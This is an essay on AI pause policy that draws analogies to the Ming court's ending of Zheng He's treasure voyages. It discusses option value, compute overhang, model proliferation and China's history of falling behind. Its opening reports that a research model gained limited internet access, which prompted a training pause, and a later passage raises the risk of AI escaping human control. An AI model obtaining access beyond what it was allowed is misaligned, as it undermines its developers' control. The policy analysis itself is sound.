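OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and now trains such models without live internet access. Eleven days is too short to show much about how easily a developer could restart after a long halt, because it keeps its staff, chips and customers. The pause resembles Yongle's suspension of the voyages in 1421, after which a fleet sailed within the year.

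A pause of several years would be harder to undo, but for different reasons than with ships. Knowledge of AI is easy to preserve and unlikely to vanish as the treasure ship designs did. A trained model consists of numerical weights, and those of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Research papers would survive as well.

People and chips are less secure. Researchers can move to countries or companies where work continues, and chips soon become outdated. If a long pause stopped sales from growing, some developers could no longer pay for the computing capacity they have ordered, and others would take it over. A lead is the least secure. In Gan's example, a year alone erases it, and restarting does not bring it back.

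Another worry is that AI development would restart too fast after a pause. If chips kept improving in the meantime, developers could then train much larger models, and society would face several years of progress at once. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for earlier cases of this in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no convincing one. This is somewhat reassuring, but few technologies have had an essential input that grew as quickly as AI computing power does now. Nothing comparable accumulated in Chinese harbours after 1433, so the treasure fleets provide no evidence either way.

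### Which choice keeps the options open

Option value usually counts in favour of waiting, because going slowly now preserves the choice to stop later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this argument in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a regulator and a company learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible, and the company gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. The best policy under worst-case assumptions is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later.

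The fleets did not fit that assumption. The Ming state could expand its navy and later break it up, as it did, so another voyage in 1435 would not have prevented it from stopping in 1440. But scrapping the ships made it harder to resume. Keeping a small fleet and its yards in working order would have preserved both choices at modest cost, so option value counts against the court's decision.

With AI, continuing may be the irreversible step. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but a handful of chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, by a factor of three to 60 a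 year on published estimates, until small, hidden clusters are enough.

Barnett thinks governments could recover from some of these losses, for example by overcoming the political influence of AI companies or persuading a state that refuses inspections to accept them. But he thinks it is almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model or to make the world forget a more efficient way to train one. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

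If Barnett is right, option value favours early restraint in AI, just as it favoured keeping some treasure ships afloat, because in both cases it makes sense to delay the step that is hard to reverse. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves out foreign rivals, and a country that slows down alone may see another take the irreversible step anyway. Governments can reduce that risk before they decide whether to pause. While most AI chips are still in a few large data centres, governments can record where the chips are and track new ones as factories make them, so that they could verify compliance with a later agreement.

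## Did stopping leave China exposed to European navies?

The cautionary argument is that ending the voyages led to the decay of Chinese naval skill, then to the European takeover of Asia's sea routes, and finally to Britain's victory in the First Opium War. These events all happened, but it is much harder to show that each led to the next over four centuries, during which the Manchu Qing dynasty also replaced the Ming.

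### The case against stopping

The strongest version comes from Landes (2006), an economic historian at Harvard, in *Why Europe and the West?*. He argues that it took more than luck for Portugal to reach India by sea in 1498. Its sailors had spent decades learning to use the South Atlantic winds and to find their latitude from the sky, and they carried better guns and powder than the people they met. He attributes China's withdrawal partly to court politics, but says that "at bottom it reflected the values and structures of Chinese society". The Ming founder wanted his subjects to stay where they were, and the state imposed the sea ban, took over profitable trades and demanded bribes. Like Diamond, Landes thinks that competition kept Europe's rulers from doing the same. By his account, China missed a second chance when it failed to learn from the Europeans who arrived in the sixteenth century.

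Some naval historians agree. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy blames conservative Confucian officials, who distrusted soldiers and merchants, for letting the navy decline. According to Joseph Needham, a British historian of Chinese science, the main fleet shrank from 400 warships to 140 by 1474.

The Independent's *500 years ago, China destroyed its world-dominating navy* popularised the economist Angus Deaton's simpler explanation, that emperors who feared the power of merchants banned ocean voyages in 1430. But the Xuande emperor ordered the seventh voyage that year, and the court's fleets competed with the merchants.

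Landes's argument is more serious, but it is hard to use against the decision of the 1430s, because if Chinese values and institutions caused both the withdrawal and the later stagnation, a few more voyages would have changed little. His best examples of lost technology don't involve ships. China had a power-driven machine for spinning hemp in the thirteenth century but never adapted it to cotton, and it stopped smelting iron with coal. Critics also question his view of Asia, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought his training in European economic history had skewed it.

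### Chinese victories at sea

After the voyages ended, the Ming could still defend their coast against the first Europeans to arrive. In 1521 a Ming force blockaded Portuguese ships near present-day Hong Kong after the court had ordered them to leave, and the Portuguese escaped with difficulty. The next year the Ming captured or destroyed two ships from a second squadron. Wang Hong, the official in charge, was impressed by the Portuguese cannon and urged the court to copy them, which it did. When the Portuguese settled at Macau in 1557, they had permission from Chinese officials and paid rent. The fights of 1521 and 1522 were small and close to the Chinese coast, so they are a poor guide to what a Ming fleet could have done off India.

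Chinese forces also defeated the Dutch. Zheng Zhilong, a former pirate who had become a Ming admiral, destroyed part of a Dutch fleet with fire ships in 1633. In 1661 his son Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga, landed on Taiwan with about 25,000 men. The main Dutch fort surrendered in February 1662 after a nine-month siege. Dutch ships carried heavier guns and sailed better against the wind, but Zheng Chenggong had far more men and was fighting near home.

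By then the Qing held Beijing, and Zheng Chenggong was fighting for what remained of the Ming cause. His family had grown powerful through private overseas trade, the kind of business the sea ban was supposed to suppress. Two centuries after Zheng He, that trade had produced the best Chinese navy. The Qing took Taiwan from Zheng Chenggong's heirs in 1683 with a fleet of more than 200 ships.

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that European guns pulled ahead of China's between about 1450 and 1550, when China fought relatively few large wars. China then caught up, partly by copying foreign weapons, and the two sides were roughly equal on land until about 1700, although Europeans kept an advantage in warships and fortresses. The decisive military gap opened between about 1760 and 1840, when Europe's states fought each other constantly and applied new science to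 gunnery, while the Qing had few enemies who could force them to improve.

The first of Andrade's gaps gives the cautionary argument some support, since it opened soon after the fleets stopped. But it closed again, and he explains it by the frequency of war. The Qing record during the later gap is a better example than the end of the treasure fleets of the danger of standing still while rivals advance. The *Age of Gunpowder* review in the *Journal of Economic History* notes that the Qing had to ask the British and Portuguese for help against pirates in 1809–10, and that the government did almost nothing to modernise its forces from the 1760s to the 1840s.

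### Steam, industry and the Opium War

Britain went to war in 1839 after a Qing official seized and destroyed the opium that British merchants were selling illegally in Guangzhou. The ships it sent included the *Nemesis*, a shallow-draft iron steamer that could attack up rivers and against the wind. In 1842 steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangzi. The British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, cutting the route that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing signed a treaty at Nanjing that August.

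Nobody had steam warships in 1433 or even in 1733. A Chinese navy that had kept building treasure ships for four hundred years would still have needed steam engines, ironworks and modern guns to stop the British on the Yangzi. The cautionary argument therefore depends on the larger claim that ending the voyages helps explain why Britain industrialized first.

Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000), the best-known account of why Europe pulled ahead of China, does not attribute this to the end of the treasure fleets. Pomeranz compares England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, and finds that living standards and market development were similar as late as about 1750. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain overcame the shortage because it had coal close to its industries and because the Americas supplied it with cotton, sugar and timber,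 much of it produced by enslaved people. To replace its cotton imports with home-grown wool in 1830, Britain would have needed roughly 23 million more acres of pasture.

Overseas expansion is central to this explanation, but that does little to help the cautionary argument, because continuing the voyages would not have given China an equivalent of the Americas. The treasure fleets sailed to busy ports around the Indian Ocean, where there was no thinly defended continent to take over.

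The main reply to Pomeranz is that Europe pulled ahead earlier. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated Chinese output per person over nearly nine centuries and concluded that even the Yangzi delta was well behind the richest parts of Europe by about 1700. The choice of region matters a good deal, and in the *Peer Vries Review Essay* (2018) Joel Mokyr suggests comparing Britain with the delta, or all of China with a larger part of Europe that includes its poorer regions. By either date, the gap opened more than two and a half centuries after the last voyage, and Broadberry and his colleagues find that Chinese incomes fell mainly under the Qing.

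### The damage done by the sea ban

The *haijin* (sea ban) did more measurable harm than the end of the voyages. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) studied records of pirate attacks along the coast in 1550–67, when the government enforced the ban rigorously after a long period of laxity. Smugglers kept no accounts, so Kung and Ma estimated where the ban had cut off the most trade from each prefecture's suitability for making silk, a major export. The rise in attacks once enforcement began was 1.3 times greater in the silk prefectures than elsewhere.

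Pirate attacks along the whole coast rose from about one a year to about thirty, according to a summary by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Many of the pirates had been merchants, and they went back to trading after the court legalised it in 1567.

This design addresses the objection that the government tightened the ban because piracy was already growing, because a general wave of disorder should have hit silk and non-silk prefectures alike. It is less able to rule out that pirates preferred silk districts because those districts were rich. Other causes probably contributed too. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* gives equal weight to a shortage of money in China at a time when Japan was producing a great deal of silver, which made smuggling between the two countries very profitable.

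Kung and Ma think their findings also help to explain China's later conflicts with Western powers over trade. That would be a reasonable argument for caution about restricting private commerce, but it does not apply to the fleets, which had stopped sailing more than a century before the crackdown.

### If the voyages had continued

A Chinese fleet might well have hindered the Portuguese at first. Zheng He had kept a fortified depot at Melaka, the port that controlled the strait between Sumatra and the Malay Peninsula. Afonso de Albuquerque captured the city in 1511 with some 18 ships and about 1,200 men. Its sultan, who paid tribute to the Ming, asked Beijing for help. The court protested but sent no ships. A force the size of Zheng He's could probably have held the city.

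Even if the voyages had continued, the fleet might easily have been elsewhere when the Portuguese attacked Malacca in 1511, since each expedition returned home. Keeping the Portuguese out would have taken permanent squadrons at several ports for generations, with guns that kept up with European ones. Superior numbers were not enough at Diu in 1509, where a Portuguese fleet defeated a larger force from Egypt and western India. The court would also have needed a reason to pay for all this before any Europeans had appeared. To affect the Opium War, a success at Malacca would have had to last until the age of steam. Continued voyages could plausibly have changed sixteenth-century South-East Asia, but any claim about their effect on China's defeat in 1842 is close to guesswork.

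The precedent argument includes the claim that the decision to stop delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. That roughly matches the 65 years between the last treasure fleet and da Gama's voyage, but those voyages were part of two different powers' expansion. Portugal had begun expanding in 1415, when it took Ceuta in North Africa. Nothing the Ming court did in the 1430s slowed Portugal down, and the absence of a Chinese fleet may have made it easier for the Portuguese to enter the Indian Ocean.

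The claim holds only if China would otherwise have become a colonial power. Wade's reading of the fleets makes that conceivable. *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, however, states that the Chinese sought "neither conquests nor colonies" and needed little that the region produced, which would mean there was no Chinese colonialism to delay. Even if Wade is right, the delay applied only to the ports that the fleets visited, not to the Americas or most of Africa.

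The end of the voyages had mixed results for the people in those ports. Melaka's rulers lost a protector who had helped them against Siam, while Sri Lankan and Sumatran rulers no longer had to fear being taken captive to Nanjing. The Portuguese, who came later, were worse than the Chinese. On his second voyage, in 1502, da Gama burned a ship carrying several hundred Muslim pilgrims and bombarded Calicut, a regular stop for Zheng He. A continued Chinese presence might have spared the region some of this violence, but it would also have meant more Chinese interference.

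Human Progress credits Columbus with opening the world to trade and counts Europe's colonies as evidence of what China missed, but it leaves out the people who were colonized. A full account would have to weigh China's losses from stopping against the harm Chinese colonies would have done to the people living in them.

### What follows for the costs of forgoing AI

None of this refutes the general worry that a country could ruin itself by giving up an important technology. The strongest form of that worry doesn't depend on the Ming example. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, as electricity was. In some simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour makes economies grow ten times as fast, or faster. Opponents of a pause conclude that stopping AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because it would in practice restrict most other technologies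 too.

Suppose two economies start out equal. One pauses and grows at 3 percent a year, while the other grows at 30 percent. After two years the second is 59 percent larger, and after ten it is about ten times as large. If the first then ends its pause and also grows at 30 percent, the ratio between them stays the same unless the first can copy the second.

Ending the treasure fleets was a different sort of loss. If the fleets had made China's income 1 percent higher, ending them would have left China 1 percent poorer, and the gap would have stayed that size. If they had raised the growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the economy would have been about 50 percent larger by 1839. Landes would presumably expect contact with the outside world to raise growth somewhat, but nobody has shown that the voyages did, and private trade kept up much of the contact after they ended.

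The electricity comparison assumes a broad and lasting halt. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods. They could have continued that work during a short halt to better generators. Similarly, people could keep finding uses for existing AI models, including in robotics, during a pause in training stronger ones. How much else the pause restricted would depend on its method. Limits on the supply of AI chips would also raise the cost of training robots, much as the sea ban affected fishermen as well as smugglers.

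The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. If both economies in the example pause for two years, neither falls behind the other, and each reaches any later level of income a little under two years late. That delay is a real loss, especially to people who would have lived longer with better medicine, but China's loss in 1842 was a defeat by a stronger rival. The Opium War is therefore relevant to a country that stops alone, but has little bearing on an agreement that binds everyone.

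The largest omission is the harm that a pause might prevent. This omission matters little in weighing what China gained and lost by stopping the fleets, because crews obeyed the court and the worst a voyage could do to China was waste money and lives. AI that escaped human control could injure its developers along with everyone else, so any judgement of a pause has to count the risk it removes. Suppose someone would accept at most a 1 percent risk of permanent catastrophe to have AI's benefits two years sooner. That person should favour a two-year joint pause if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, but the size of that cut cannot be estimated from the history of Chinese shipping.

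Some people who make the electricity comparison answer that major technologies have always destroyed some people's way of life. Farming wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, yet few people today would undo it. Some add that future AI systems may also have lives worth counting. But the hunter-gatherers who died did not share in the gains, and neither did the pilgrims off Calicut. People who would be harmed by a change are not obliged to accept it just because later generations will be glad of it.

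### China's memory of falling behind

Chinese leaders have drawn their own lesson from this history, and it affects whether a joint pause is possible. In October 1984, the month the Communist Party adopted its main market reforms, Deng Xiaoping told a party commission that China had still been open when Zheng He sailed. He said that the dynasty declined after Yongle's death, and that some three hundred years of isolation, counting from the middle of the Ming, had made the country poor, backward and ignorant. Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists in June 2014 that he had long wondered why the country's technology began to fall behind in the late Ming and early Qing, a period that starts about two centuries after the fleets stopped. He mentioned the Kangxi Emperor, who studied Western science with missionaries in the decades around 1700 but did little to spread it beyond the court.

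Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces the same concern further back in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. Kang Youwei, a late Qing reformer, argued that Europe's strength came from material power rather than philosophy, and that China should send students abroad to bring home the skills to build industry and a modern navy. The 1991 Gulf War was another shock, convincing Chinese officers that their forces were decades behind America's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive AI model in December 2024 despite American limits on chip exports, many people in China saw it as a victory over containment. Bequelin's essay is an interpretation, and he thinks the state's wish to monitor society also matters to its AI policy.

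Official AI policy fits this pattern. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must rely on itself in AI, though he also said that the technology brought unprecedented risks. Attitudes may be changing as China catches up. *The AI industrial revolution* (Chow, 2026) reports a lecture by Erik Baark, a scholar of Chinese innovation. Needham had asked why the Industrial Revolution did not happen in China, and Baark asks instead why China can now contribute so much to world science.

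A government that remembers its history this way is unlikely to give up frontier AI alone. It could still agree to a limit that also binds the United States, but it would have more reason to accept a common ceiling that it could catch up to than a freeze at current levels. American leaders would find it harder to win domestic support for such a ceiling than for a freeze.
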